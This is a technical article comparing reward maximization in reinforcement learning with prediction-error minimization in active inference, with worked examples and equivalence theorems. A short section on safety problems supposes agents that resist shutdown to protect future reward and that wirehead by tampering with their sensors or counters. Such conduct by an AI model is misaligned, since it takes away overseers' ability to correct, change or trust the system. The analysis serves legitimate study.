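# Prediction-Error Minimization and Reward Maximization as Sources of Goal-Directed Behavior

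## Two ways to give a machine a goal

An artificial agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. To give it a goal, a designer has to build in a standard for comparing courses of action. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, the agent receives numerical rewards and chooses actions that maximize their expected total. In active inference, which grew out of theoretical neuroscience, the agent has a probability model of its world that assigns high probability to certain outcomes, and it acts to make those outcomes occur. Many familiar arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous describe agents that maximize reward, and it is not obvious which of them also apply to agents that act to fulfil their predictions.

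### Reward and return

Both kinds of agent interact with their environment in the same loop. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook on reinforcement learning, describes this loop in discrete time steps. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. One step later, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment enters a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A policy is the rule that links states to actions. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. Real agents rarely have access to that much information, so they have to infer the state from observations. In an example from *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020), the temperature of a heat source is the hidden state, and the warmth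 that a sensor registers is the observation.

A reward maximizer looks past the next reward to the expected return, which is the average, over everything that might happen, of

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards still to come and γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Tasks with a natural end, such as a game, can do without the discount.

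Sutton and Barto's recycling robot shows why the sum of rewards matters. The robot earns 1 for each drink can it collects, and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue and recharge it. Suppose the battery is low, a successful search finds one can, and one search in five on a low battery ends in a rescue. Searching now has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, while going to the charger earns nothing. Over two steps, however, recharging and then searching yields 1, while searching twice yields only 0.56, so the robot recharges first even though charging itself is never rewarded.

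Sutton and Barto propose the "reward hypothesis", that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing an expected sum of rewards. They require the reward to express what the designer wants achieved, without specifying how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find ways to take them and still lose the game. They also treat the computation of reward as part of the environment, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. This is an assumption of the formalism, and a physical robot with access to its own wiring may not satisfy it.

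### Surprise, KL divergence and free energy

A predictive agent starts from a generative model, a joint probability p(s, o) over hidden states s and observations o. This is the product of a prior p(s), the probability of each state before any observation, and a likelihood p(o|s), the probability of each observation given that state. A medical test is an example small enough to work through by hand, using figures from *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026). One person in a hundred has the disease. The test is positive for 95% of the people who have it and 15% of those who do not.

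Surprise is −ln p(o), the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to an observation. In *The free energy principle for action and perception*, Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017) prefer the word "surprisal" because the everyday term has caused much confusion. The quantity measures how atypical an observation is, not whether anyone feels surprised. A positive test has probability 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.15 = 0.158, so its surprise is −ln 0.158 = 1.845. A negative test has probability 0.842 and surprise 0.172. An outcome to which the model gives probability 1 has zero surprise.

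The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution q lies from another, p:

KL[q‖p] = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s)]

The divergence is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. After a positive test, Bayes' rule puts the chance of disease at 0.0095 / 0.158, or about 6%. If a doctor ignores the test and stays at 1%, the divergence of that belief from the correct one is 0.034. If the doctor mistakes the test's 95% sensitivity for the patient's chance of disease, the divergence is 2.475. Swapping the 1% and 6% beliefs in the formula changes the result from 0.034 to 0.059, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

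Variational free energy combines the two quantities. For a belief q about the hidden state,

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s, o)] = KL[q(s)‖p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The second expression follows from the first because p(s, o) = p(s|o) p(o). This second expression is the sum of the surprise and the KL divergence of the agent's belief from the correct one. Since a KL divergence is never negative, free energy cannot be lower than surprise. The doctor who ignored the test has a free energy of 1.845 + 0.034 = 1.879, and the one who misread it has 4.320. A doctor who reasons correctly has a free energy equal to the surprise, 1.845.

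With two hidden states, an agent does not need F because it can compute the surprise directly. In a realistic model, direct computation is infeasible because p(o) is a sum over every possible hidden state. De Vries considers a modest model of 80 parameters with ten possible values each, for which the sum has 10⁸⁰ terms. The first expression for F involves only the belief q and the joint probability, so an agent can search for the best q within a manageable family and accept the approximation.

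Good reasoning takes the doctor down to 1.845 and no further. To get lower, the observation would have to be different.

### A thermostat that moves

Buckley and colleagues built a small simulated agent that lowers its free energy by both routes. It moves along a line near a heat source, senses the local temperature and how fast that temperature is changing, and can set its own velocity. Its model includes an expectation that the temperature drifts toward 4, although the temperature at any given spot is actually constant. If all the noise in the model is Gaussian (bell-shaped), free energy reduces to a sum of squared prediction errors, each divided by a variance, apart from terms that do not matter here. A small variance means that the model assigns high confidence, or precision, to that item.

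A cut-down version with one sensor reading, one expectation and both variances set to 1 shows the arithmetic. The quantity to reduce is

½[(reading − belief)² + (belief − 4)²]

The agent starts where the temperature is 20. If it believes the sensor fully, the total is 128. Shifting the belief to 12 halves this to 64, the minimum possible without moving. If the agent then moves away from the heat until the sensor reads 4, and its belief follows, both errors fall to zero. The full simulation followed the same order, with belief changing before position. The agent could not move before time 25, and until then inference alone lowered its free energy. The estimated temperature settled between the sensed and desired values. Once the agent could move, it went to where the temperature was 4. This required knowledge of how its own motion changes what it senses, which Buckley and colleagues built in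 by hand.

The false expectation can serve as a goal only while the agent keeps it despite contrary evidence. In another run, without movement, Buckley and colleagues assigned far more confidence to the sensors than to the internal model. The estimate then matched the true temperature, and the expectation of 4 had no apparent effect. Such an agent would have little reason to move even if it could, because the rule for action responds to a mismatch between sensed and inferred changes, and almost no mismatch would remain. A prediction that is to serve as a goal therefore must not give way to data as an ordinary hypothesis should, at least until the agent has had the chance to act.

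### Where the two traditions come from

Reinforcement learning grew out of control engineering and the psychology of animal learning. In the 1950s, the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out how to plan a sequence of decisions by computing the long-run value of each state. By then, psychologists had spent decades studying how rewards shape behavior through trial and error. Researchers combined the two approaches in the 1980s. Sutton and Barto's terms "agent", "environment" and "action" correspond to the engineering terms "controller", "plant" and "control signal".

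The other tradition begins with Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, who proposed that perception is a kind of unconscious inference from sensations to their causes. Helmholtz also gave thermodynamics its notion of free energy, the energy in a system that is available to do work. Kenny (2025) recounts in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* that, much later, Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators connected the two ideas when they noticed that approximate Bayesian inference amounts to optimizing a quantity with the same mathematical form as Helmholtz's free energy. The tradition also drew on cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback and control in animals and machines, for the idea of homeostasis, which means actively keeping variables such as blood sugar within a livable range. It took predictive coding from neuroscience,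 the theory that higher levels of the brain send predictions downward while lower levels send back only the errors.

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, combined these ideas in his free energy principle. According to *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020), the principle began in 2005 as a theory of how the cortex responds to stimuli, and it built on the free energy version of predictive coding that Hinton and Peter Dayan had introduced with their "Helmholtz machine". Friston later extended it to action and then to self-maintaining systems in general. Gottwald and Braun caution that free energy is only a mathematical measure of mismatch, so any biological content has to come from somewhere else, and in Friston's theory it comes from homeostasis.

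### A principle, a recipe and a training objective

Kenny observes that writers usually conflate active inference with the free energy principle. They often mix in plain surprise minimization too. The three require different kinds of evidence, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

The free energy principle is a claim about systems that persist. In de Vries's summary, it assumes that a system and its surroundings follow noisy dynamics, that the probabilities of their states become stable over time, and that inside and outside influence each other only through a "Markov blanket", a layer of sensory and active states. Under these assumptions, the system tends to return to its more probable, and therefore less surprising, states. Its internal states can also be interpreted as beliefs about the outside world, though de Vries grants that the dynamics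 do not require this interpretation. The principle also does not specify what an engineer should build.

To build an agent using active inference, the designer writes a generative model that includes prior preferences, a distribution that gives high probability to the outcomes the designer wants. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as an "optimism bias". The agent updates its beliefs by minimizing variational free energy and selects plans by minimizing expected free energy, a score that also reflects how much the agent would learn from a plan's observations. (Papers in this field call a plan, or sequence of actions, a "policy", a word that has a different meaning in reinforcement learning.) There is no special reward channel. In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) treat a reward as another observation, which the agent may or may not prefer.

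An engineer can use the recipe without accepting the principle. Kenny derives an agent of this type from standard approximation methods and a single KL criterion, without using expected free energy. The test of the recipe is how well its agents perform, and the results are mixed. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) cites a growing set of experiments in which active inference agents often perform comparably to classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks, though most of them depend on a learned world model and often on explicit planning. De Vries, who argues for the approach, concedes that its engineering advantages have appeared only in small-scale experiments.

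Surprise minimization, in the narrow sense, is a training objective. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, give an agent the reward

r = ln p(s)

where p is a probability model that the agent keeps fitting to the states it has met so far in the episode. Familiar states therefore pay more. The policy also receives the model's current parameters as input, so that it can learn how today's actions change what will count as surprising tomorrow. Nobody specifies preferences, and what the agent comes to seek depends on its own history. The free energy principle inspired the method, but an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm does the training, and the result is formally a reward maximizer whose reward happens to be negative surprise. It is also the design most plainly exposed to the dark-room problem, the objection that such an agent should find an unchanging place and stay there.

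If a SMiRL agent learns to play a video game, that isn't evidence for or against the claim that living things minimize free energy. A theorem about steady states also doesn't guarantee that an active inference robot will work.

### Four safety problems

Four problems come up repeatedly in arguments about whether advanced agents would be safe. None of their definitions requires a reward, though the usual examples include one.

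Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different goals would pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. The recycling robot earns reward only for cans, but it still goes to its charger, and a robot rewarded for delivering mail would do the same.

Wireheading means raising the measured value of an objective by tampering with the sensors or signals that report it. The recycling robot would be wireheading if it short-circuited its can counter and received reward without collecting cans.

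Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to let people correct it, change it or shut it down. A robot that could gather more cans tomorrow loses expected return if someone switches it off tonight, so maximizing return favors resisting the shutdown unless the designer compensates for the loss.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that fitted the training data but was not the intended one. For example, an agent might lose a point for every step it spends in a maze, which is a sound reward for learning to escape. But if every training maze had its exit beside a green door, the agent may learn to seek green doors instead, and it will then keep finding them skilfully in mazes where the exit is somewhere else.

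## How active inference turns predictions into actions

How an active inference agent turns its predictions into actions determines whether it shares these four safety problems. Most simulated active inference agents repeat the same cycle at each discrete time step.

### One decision cycle

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) uses a maze small enough for readers to follow the cycle by hand. The maze has a starting point, a junction, left and right arms, and a side spot with a cue. One arm holds a reward, but the agent can find out which one only at the cue.

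The agent begins by inferring the hidden state. It minimizes variational free energy given what it has observed so far, which at the outset leaves it sure of its location and undecided, at 50% each, between the arms. It then considers plans. Four possible moves and a horizon of four steps make 4⁴ = 256 of them, and for each one the agent runs its generative model forward to predict the states it would pass through and what it would observe there. Each plan gets a score G, its expected free energy, where lower is better. The scores become probabilities:

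q(π) ∝ exp(−G(π))

where π stands for a plan. Of two plans whose scores differ by 1, the better one is about 2.7 times as probable.

The agent still has to choose a single move. It could take the first move of the most probable plan. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) uses a common alternative, in which the agent adds up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with each move and takes the move with the largest total. If the best plan has probability 0.4 and starts with "left", while two others at 0.3 each start with "down", the agent goes down. It then receives a new observation, updates its beliefs and plans again. An agent that has seen the cue knows which arm holds the reward, so its next plan takes it there. The agent also learns on a slower timescale, using its experience at intervals to revise the model itself, for example the probability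 that a given move leads where the agent expected.

A plan in this sense is a fixed list of moves, so its later moves cannot depend on what the agent observes along the way. Nuijten and colleagues also built a maze in which moves can misfire, and there a standard planner visited the cue in only 66% of 200 episodes. It scored each list separately, and no single list includes the reaction to whatever the cue reveals, so the planner underestimated the cue's usefulness. Two methods that anticipate such reactions visited the cue in every episode.

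### Movement as a fulfilled prediction

A decision such as "go left" still has to become muscle activity. A conventional controller would compute the forces required. In active inference, the agent instead predicts what its body will feel once the movement is complete. If it has decided to bend its elbow to 90 degrees but senses an angle of 60, the prediction error is 30 degrees, and reflexes contract the muscles until the error is gone. The agent has to give the prediction more weight than its present sensations, or it would conclude that its arm is at 60 degrees and leave it there.

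*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) connects this view with two theories of human motor control, the equilibrium-point hypothesis and referent control. On both, the nervous system sets a posture and lets muscles and reflexes settle into it, so it may not need explicit information about its own motor signals. The rival view is that the brain keeps a copy of each command. An agent without such a copy has to infer from its observations what it has been doing, and its plan probabilities get a second term:

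q(π) ∝ exp(−G(π) − F(π))

Here F(π) is the variational free energy of the observations so far, assuming the agent has been following plan π. It is high for plans that do not fit what happened. In two simulated navigation tasks, agents that did not know their own actions performed about as well as agents that did. This is evidence about planning on a grid, but the account of muscles and reflexes remains a hypothesis about brains. A robot with the same planner can use ordinary motor control.

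### Prior preferences

The goal enters the cycle through the prior preferences, a distribution C over states or observations that is the same for every plan. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes preferred outcomes as prior beliefs, but they differ from ordinary beliefs because the agent also holds a separate forecast, q(s|π), of the states each plan would lead to. The agent needs both because, as Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) point out in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, an agent with only a model biased toward its preferences would seem bound to make biased inferences about the present as well.

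Keeping forecasts separate from preferences also avoids an error that Nuijten and colleagues call optimistic inference. The error can arise when an agent plans by assuming that it has succeeded and inferring which actions it most probably took. If it assumes that it has won the lottery, it will infer that it bought a ticket, and so it buys one. G, by contrast, is an average over all forecast outcomes, including those in which the ticket loses.

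The designer normally has to write C in advance, since these agents in general cannot learn what they should do, although some variants learn their preferences from experience. A designer who already has a reward function r can set

C(o) ∝ exp(r(o))

so that ln C is the reward plus a constant. Doubling all the rewards then squares the odds between any two outcomes. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, prove under which conditions an agent that minimizes G also maximizes reward.

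### Two forms of expected free energy

Let p̃(s, o) be the generative model with the preferences built in, and let E[…] be the average over the states and observations that the agent predicts under a plan. Expected free energy is

G(π) = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(s, o)]

Suppose the preferences concern states. Then p̃(s, o) = C(s) p(o|s), the preferred probability of each state times the ordinary likelihood of each observation. Splitting the logarithm gives

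G(π) = KL[q(s|π)‖C(s)] + E[H(o|s)]

The KL divergence, called risk, measures how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones. The other term, ambiguity, depends on H(o|s), the entropy, or average surprise, of the observations that a given state produces. This entropy is near zero in a state with a clear signpost and high in a foggy one. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, compare the preference for low ambiguity to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, where one can at least see whether they are there. If the agent is also unsure of the rules of its world, G has a further term, novelty, which lowers the score of plans that would teach it those rules.

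The same model can be factored the other way, as p̃(s, o) = p̃(o) p̃(s|o). This gives

G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] + E[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(s|o)]

At this point an approximation comes in. The agent replaces p̃(s|o), the posterior of the model with preferences built in, with q(s|o, π), the belief it would itself hold after following the plan and observing o. Writing C(o) for p̃(o), the result is

G(π) ≈ −E[ln C(o)] − E[KL[q(s|o, π)‖q(s|π)]]

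The first term is low when the plan leads to preferred observations. The second term subtracts the information gain, which is how far observations would move the agent's beliefs on average.

Millidge and colleagues say the substitution assumes that inference has succeeded, meaning that the approximate posterior matches the true one. The error it introduces is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so the information-gain form is never higher than risk plus ambiguity. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues therefore write the relation as an inequality. With preferences over states, some error can remain even if the agent reasons perfectly, because the agent's own belief replaces a posterior that C has distorted. If the designer defines preferences over observations instead, exact inference removes the error, and risk becomes KL[q(o|π)‖C(o)].

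The sum of risk and ambiguity also contains information gain, but splits it between the two terms. Information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity, and *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) shows that the risk term contains this entropy when preferences are over observations. The paper also shows that if the dynamics are linear and the noise is Gaussian and of fixed size, all plans yield the same information gain, so it cannot favor one plan over another. Information gain affects the choice of plan again when the noise depends on where the agent is.

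### A coin that affects nothing

Suppose a robot can return to its charger through two corridors of equal length. A screen in the left corridor shows how a fair coin landed, and a screen in the right corridor is blank. The coin has no effect on what the robot will do or receive, and C assigns the same probability to every observation the robot might make on the way.

The preference term is then the same for both corridors. Before setting out, the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 each to heads and tails. If the screen shows heads, its belief moves to 1 and 0, and the KL divergence between the new belief and the old is 1 × ln(1/0.5) = ln 2. Tails gives the same result, so the information gain is ln 2 = 0.693 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) in the left corridor and zero in the right. G is therefore 0.693 lower for the left corridor, which makes the plan of going left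 twice as probable as the plan of going right. A robot that always takes the more probable plan will go left every time until it has seen the coin. After that, the information gain is zero in both corridors and the two plans are equally probable, unless someone tosses the coin again.

A Bayes-optimal reward maximizer, one that plans for every observation it might make and how it would respond, values the coin at exactly zero. Information can raise its expected return only by changing a later decision, and no decision here depends on the coin. The same agent will give up some reward for information it can use. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues write that maximizing expected reward does not "intrinsically value" information, and illustrate this with a T-maze in which one arm pays $1,000 per step and the other costs $1,000 per step. Their reward agent looks only one step ahead, so it makes its first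 move at random, because all four locations have an expected immediate reward of zero. Over the two steps of the task, staying put is worth nothing on average, while going to the cue and then to the good arm is worth $1,000. Trying an arm at random and then going to the good one also averages $1,000. A reward maximizer that planned both steps would never stay where it was.

Both designs can thus produce exploration, but in different ways. An active inference agent of this form values information for its own sake, in the same units as its goals. In reinforcement learning, engineers often add a similar bonus by hand.

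### The disputed origin of G

Proponents have often presented the information term as a consequence of the free energy principle, which would distinguish it from such bonuses. Millidge and colleagues reconstruct the proponents' original argument as a reductio. An agent that minimizes free energy must expect to keep doing so, because otherwise it would choose plans that raise its free energy and so would not minimize it. It should therefore favor plans with low future free energy, which G is supposed to measure.

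Millidge and colleagues accept the reasoning up to the last step. They write down what they regard as the natural extension of variational free energy to a future observation, the free energy of the future (FEF), and set it beside G:

FEF(π) = E[ln q(s|o, π) − ln p̃(s, o)]

G(π) = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(s, o)]

"Whence the Expected Free Energy?" compares the expected free energy, G, with the free energy of the future (FEF). The FEF uses the belief the agent would hold after an observation, as ordinary free energy does, while G uses the belief from before it. G therefore equals the FEF minus the information gain, so the drive to explore is built into its definition. According to the paper, the FEF is an upper bound on the expected surprise of future observations, and minimizing it tightens the bound. When inference is accurate, G is a lower bound, so minimizing G moves it further from the expected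 surprise it is supposed to track.

They also overstate the case when they claim that an FEF agent would explore as little as possible. They base this on one expansion of the formula, in which information gain has a plus sign. Their own appendix also expands the FEF as −E[ln C(o)] plus the error of the approximate posterior. If that error is zero, only the expected log preference is left, and the coin has no positive or negative value to the agent, just as it has none to a reward maximizer. This does not affect their main argument that carrying free energy forward in time does not by itself produce curiosity.

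Their proposed replacement is the free energy of the expected future (FEEF), the divergence between everything the agent predicts and everything it prefers:

FEEF(π) = KL[q(s, o|π)‖p̃(s, o)] ≈ E[KL[q(o|s)‖C(o)]] − information gain

Once an observation has arrived, the FEEF reduces to ordinary variational free energy, so one objective can serve for both perception and planning. In *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) use the FEEF with rewards treated as one kind of observation, and show that it is an upper bound on the divergence between predicted and preferred observations. The FEEF equals G minus the ambiguity, so if a third corridor had a screen flickering at random between two equally preferred images, an FEEF agent would value the flicker at ln 2, as much as the coin, although it would learn nothing from it.

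Defenders of G have derived it in several ways. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston considers a system that settles into a steady state and derives G as an upper bound on the surprise of its future "autonomous" states, meaning its internal states and the states through which it acts. This is compatible with the lower bound of Millidge and colleagues, which concerns the surprise of observations. But the derivation assumes a steady state, and a designer of artificial agents may have no reason to make that assumption.

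The 2024 derivation by Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues starts from "precise" agents, for which a complete history of the surroundings, s, determines everything the agent observes and does. For any such history compatible with a course of action a, P(s|a) = P(s)/P(a). The difference of logarithms in the expected free energy, G, is then −ln P(a), so the agent takes actions with low G more often. The algebra is sound, but the "preferences" in it are the probabilities of what happens to the agent, averaged over whatever it does, so the result describes the agent's behavior without establishing what it should do. The ambiguity term is also zero under this assumption, because a complete history leaves no uncertainty about the observations. Ambiguity becomes positive only in a coarser model, which no longer meets the assumption.

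The most developed recent defense comes from Nuijten and colleagues, who add "epistemic priors" to the generative model. These are extra factors that make a plan more probable if it keeps many future states open, leads to clear observations or teaches the agent about unknown parameters. Minimizing variational free energy then amounts to minimizing the expected value of G plus a complexity penalty for changing beliefs. This answers the complaint that perception and planning have different objectives. It does not show that free energy minimization implies curiosity, because, as Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge, they constructed the priors to make G appear. Unlike ordinary priors, these also depend on beliefs the agent is still computing.

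In their experiment in the first maze, agents with the epistemic priors visited the cue in every one of 200 episodes and always found the reward, while agents without them never visited it and succeeded about half the time. The priors therefore account for the difference, at least compared with the two planners tested. Neither planner allows for what it would do after seeing the cue. A Bayes-optimal reward maximizer does, so it would visit the cue too. *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, from late 2025, briefly describes planning as arising from a prior on courses of action that minimize G. On this account, G is part of the agent's specification and has to be justified by how agents built with it behave.

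### Preferences over observations or hidden states

*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) distinguishes four formulations of expected free energy (G) in the literature, including one with risk over states and one with risk over observations. Authors sometimes treat these as interchangeable. Millidge and colleagues call the formulations mathematically equivalent, but also say that switching from desired observations to desired states may change behavior.

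Suppose that C in the coin example now gives equal probability to four hidden states, with the robot in the left or right corridor and the coin at heads or tails. Looking at a screen does not change the coin, so the risk is the same in both corridors. Ambiguity is zero in both, since the coin determines what the left screen shows and the right screen is always blank. The robot therefore no longer prefers either corridor. Equal preferences over these states imply unequal preferences over observations, because the blank screen gets a probability of 1/2 while heads and tails get 1/4 each. This preference for the blank screen exactly cancels the information gain from the left screen. If the right screen flickered at random instead, its ambiguity would be ln 2 and the robot would avoid it.

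The table gives the value of each screen in nats, compared with a blank one, for exact inference and equal preferences.

| Objective | Screen showing the coin | Screen flickering at random |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0 | 0 |
| G, preferences over observations | +0.693 | 0 |
| G, preferences over hidden states | 0 | −0.693 |
| Free energy of the expected future | +0.693 | +0.693 |

Anyone who says that "active inference agents seek information" needs to specify which version of active inference they mean. Torresan and colleagues put preferences on states when the agent can observe the state directly, and on observations otherwise. Preferences on observations are easier for an engineer, who may not know how to describe the desired state of the world but can specify a desired sensor reading. However, an agent could satisfy these preferences by tampering with the sensor.

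### Soft and hard preferences

C also determines how strongly the agent wants its goal. Hard preferences put nearly all the probability on one outcome, while soft preferences spread it out. The designer cannot set any probability to zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so every plan with the slightest chance of that outcome would get an infinitely bad score.

Because goals and information are measured in the same unit, the hardness of the preferences in C determines how the agent weighs one against the other. Suppose there are four possible observations. One plan always leads to the agent's favorite. Another leads to one of two less preferred observations, depending on how a coin landed, and so reveals the result. With soft preferences of 0.4 for the favorite and 0.2 for each of the others, the first plan scores −ln 0.4 = 0.916, and the second scores 1.609 − 0.693 = 0.916.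 The agent is indifferent between reaching its goal and learning about a coin that has no bearing on that goal. With hard preferences of 0.97 and 0.01, the scores are 0.030 and 3.912, and the chance to learn about the coin has almost no influence on the agent's choice.

Torresan and colleagues compared hard and soft preferences on a three-by-three grid, where agents had to learn what their moves did while trying to get from one corner to the opposite one. Some agents also had a preferred square for each time step, which marked out a route. There were ten agents of each type, each with 200 episodes. Among agents with a marked route, all ten with hard preferences reached the goal in every episode from the eighth on, while some with soft preferences still failed occasionally after the main learning phase. Without a route, both kinds learned more slowly and did worse. Agents with soft preferences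 did slightly better in that case, but the difference is too small to mean much with ten agents of each type.

The agents that followed a marked route learned less about how their world worked than those without one. The agents without a marked route eventually discovered all six shortest paths to the goal. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if a path were blocked, but did not test this.

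## When the two objectives choose the same actions

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues prove when an active inference agent takes the same actions as a reward maximizer. They add a positive parameter β to the usual conversion of rewards into preferences, setting C(s) ∝ exp(βR(s)), where R(s) is the reward in state s. A larger β makes the agent prefer high-reward states more strongly. They start with the simplest case, in which the agent sees the state directly, knows every transition probability and acts for a fixed number of steps without discounting.

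### Hardening the preferences

If nothing is hidden, there is no ambiguity, and expected free energy is just the divergence of the predicted states from the preferred ones. Putting the converted reward into the formula gives

G(π) = KL[q(s|π)‖C(s)] = −βE[R] − H[q(s|π)] + constant

where s now stands for the whole sequence of future states, R for its total reward and H for the entropy of the sequences that plan π might produce. The constant is the same for every plan. The agent therefore maximizes β times the expected reward, plus the entropy. In a finite problem the entropy has a ceiling, while the reward term grows with β. Lemma 14 of the paper follows: as β goes to infinity, any plan that minimizes G also maximizes expected reward.

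Suppose one plan is certain to lead to a state worth 1, and another leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0.8. The second plan has a lower average reward, 0.9, but an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693. It scores better when 0.1β is less than 0.693, so an agent chooses it over the higher-reward plan only if β is below about 6.9.

A large β is enough. An infinite β would put zeros into C, and the agent would stop working. The lemma is about the limit of the agent's choice as β grows. Da Costa and colleagues sometimes describe it as a result about agents whose preferences lie entirely on reward-maximizing states, which is less precise than what they prove.

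When several plans share the highest expected reward, the β terms cancel and the agent chooses the one whose outcomes have the highest entropy, however strong its preferences are. Suppose a robot can recharge at a fixed dock or ride a shuttle that stops at random at one of two equally good docks. It rides the shuttle, which scores better by ln 2. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as keeping options open, but entropy also counts variety that the agent does not control, such as where the shuttle stops. The difference between random outcomes and options the agent can choose from matters for arguments about power-seeking.

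The lemma also holds when the agent must infer the state, if its inference is exact. When plans tie, the agent then chooses the one that maximizes the difference between the entropy of future states and ambiguity.

### Looking more than one step ahead

A decision rule is Bellman optimal if no other rule has a higher expected return from any state at any time. The standard active inference scheme gives each move the total probability of all the plans that begin with it. Theorem 15 shows that this scheme is Bellman optimal in the limit of large β when only one move remains, because each plan is then a single move and the lemma applies directly. The guarantee does not hold when two or more moves remain.

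Da Costa and colleagues attribute the failure to the sum, which includes courses of action that the agent would later have no reason to follow. But the error remains even as β grows and the best plans dominate the sum, because each plan is a fixed list of moves. Suppose a robot can wait for a sure payment of 0.7, or go through a door that leads to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has two buttons. The left button pays 1 in the first room, the right button pays 1 in the second, and the other button in each room pays nothing. The robot can see which room it is in, but a fixed plan has to name the button in advance, so every plan that uses the door is worth 0.5 on average. The standard agent with a large β therefore waits for the 0.7, while a reward maximizer goes through the door, sees which room it is in and collects 1. The standard agent replans at every step, so it would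 also have pressed the correct button if it had gone through the door.

"Sophisticated inference", a recursive scheme that Friston and collaborators published in 2021, corrects this. It scores an action a in state s by

G(a|s) = KL[q(s′|s, a)‖C(s′)] + E[G(a′|s′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that minimizes G from there. At the last step the second term disappears. The agent works out the best final action for every state it might be in, then uses those results to find the best action one step earlier, and continues back to the present. For the door, it finds that each room contains a button worth 1, so it goes through.

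Reward maximizers have long used the same procedure, called backward induction, which Zermelo developed in 1913 to prove that chess has optimal strategies. By Theorem 16, the recursive scheme coincides with backward induction as β goes to infinity. In this limit, it is therefore Bellman optimal at any finite horizon and again breaks ties in favor of the most varied future.

Both theorems assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and the reward function. When states are hidden, they also assume exact inference, which the published version of sophisticated inference does not generally perform. Da Costa and colleagues still expect sophisticated inference to "vastly outperform" the standard scheme on most reward tasks. The theorems make this plausible but do not prove it, and the maze results of Nuijten and colleagues for planners that anticipate their own reactions also lend it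 some support.

### A 70/30 preference

With softer preferences, the two objectives can lead to different actions even over a single step. Sajid and colleagues call the contrast between reward and preference "a false distinction" in one sense, but write that being consistent with a distribution still differs from maximizing reward.

Suppose C gives probability 0.7 to place A and 0.3 to place B. A robot can go to A, go to B, or board a shuttle that takes 70% of its passengers to A and the rest to B. The table compares an agent that minimizes the divergence from C with an agent that receives ln C as its reward.

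| Plan | Divergence from C (lower is better) | Expected reward, ln C (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 0.357 | −0.357 |
| Board the shuttle | 0 | −0.611 |
| Go to B | 1.204 | −1.204 |

The first agent boards the shuttle and the second goes to A. The two columns differ only for the shuttle, where the gap of 0.611 is the entropy of its destination. If the designer strengthens the preferences by raising β from 1, the first agent switches to A at about β = 2.4, where C gives A a probability of 0.88.

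Expected free energy compares C with the agent's forecast, so only uncertainty in the forecast can match a spread-out preference. The first agent therefore isn't trying to spend 70% of its time at A, although the description by Sajid and colleagues suggests that it would. Over ten days, going to A every day has a total divergence of 3.57. A fixed timetable of seven days at A and three at B has a divergence of 6.11, even though it would satisfy an agent that aimed for long-run frequencies. Boarding the shuttle every morning has a divergence of 0.

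The agent's behavior also depends on how it turns scores into actions. If there is no shuttle, the plan probabilities exp(−G) are exactly 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. An agent that picks its plan at random with these probabilities goes to A 70% of the time, while an agent that takes the most probable plan always goes to A.

### Whether a reward could do the same

In any one environment, a designer could reproduce the shuttle choice by rewarding the robot for boarding. But if the route changes and the shuttle takes nine in ten passengers to B, the shuttle's divergence from C rises to 0.794. The agent with preferences then goes directly to A, while the agent rewarded for boarding still boards. A fair comparison therefore needs a reward that depends on where the robot ends up and ranks plans correctly whatever the shuttle does.

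No such reward exists. If a plan reaches A with probability p, its expected reward is p × R(A) + (1 − p) × R(B). This is a straight line in p, so it is either flat or highest at one end, and it cannot peak at p = 0.7 as it would have to in order to match the agent with preferences.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the general reason. They treat a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does. They identify five axioms the ranking must satisfy for a reward to represent it. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory. One of these, independence, requires that anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefer a lottery with the apple as a prize to the same lottery with the banana in its place.

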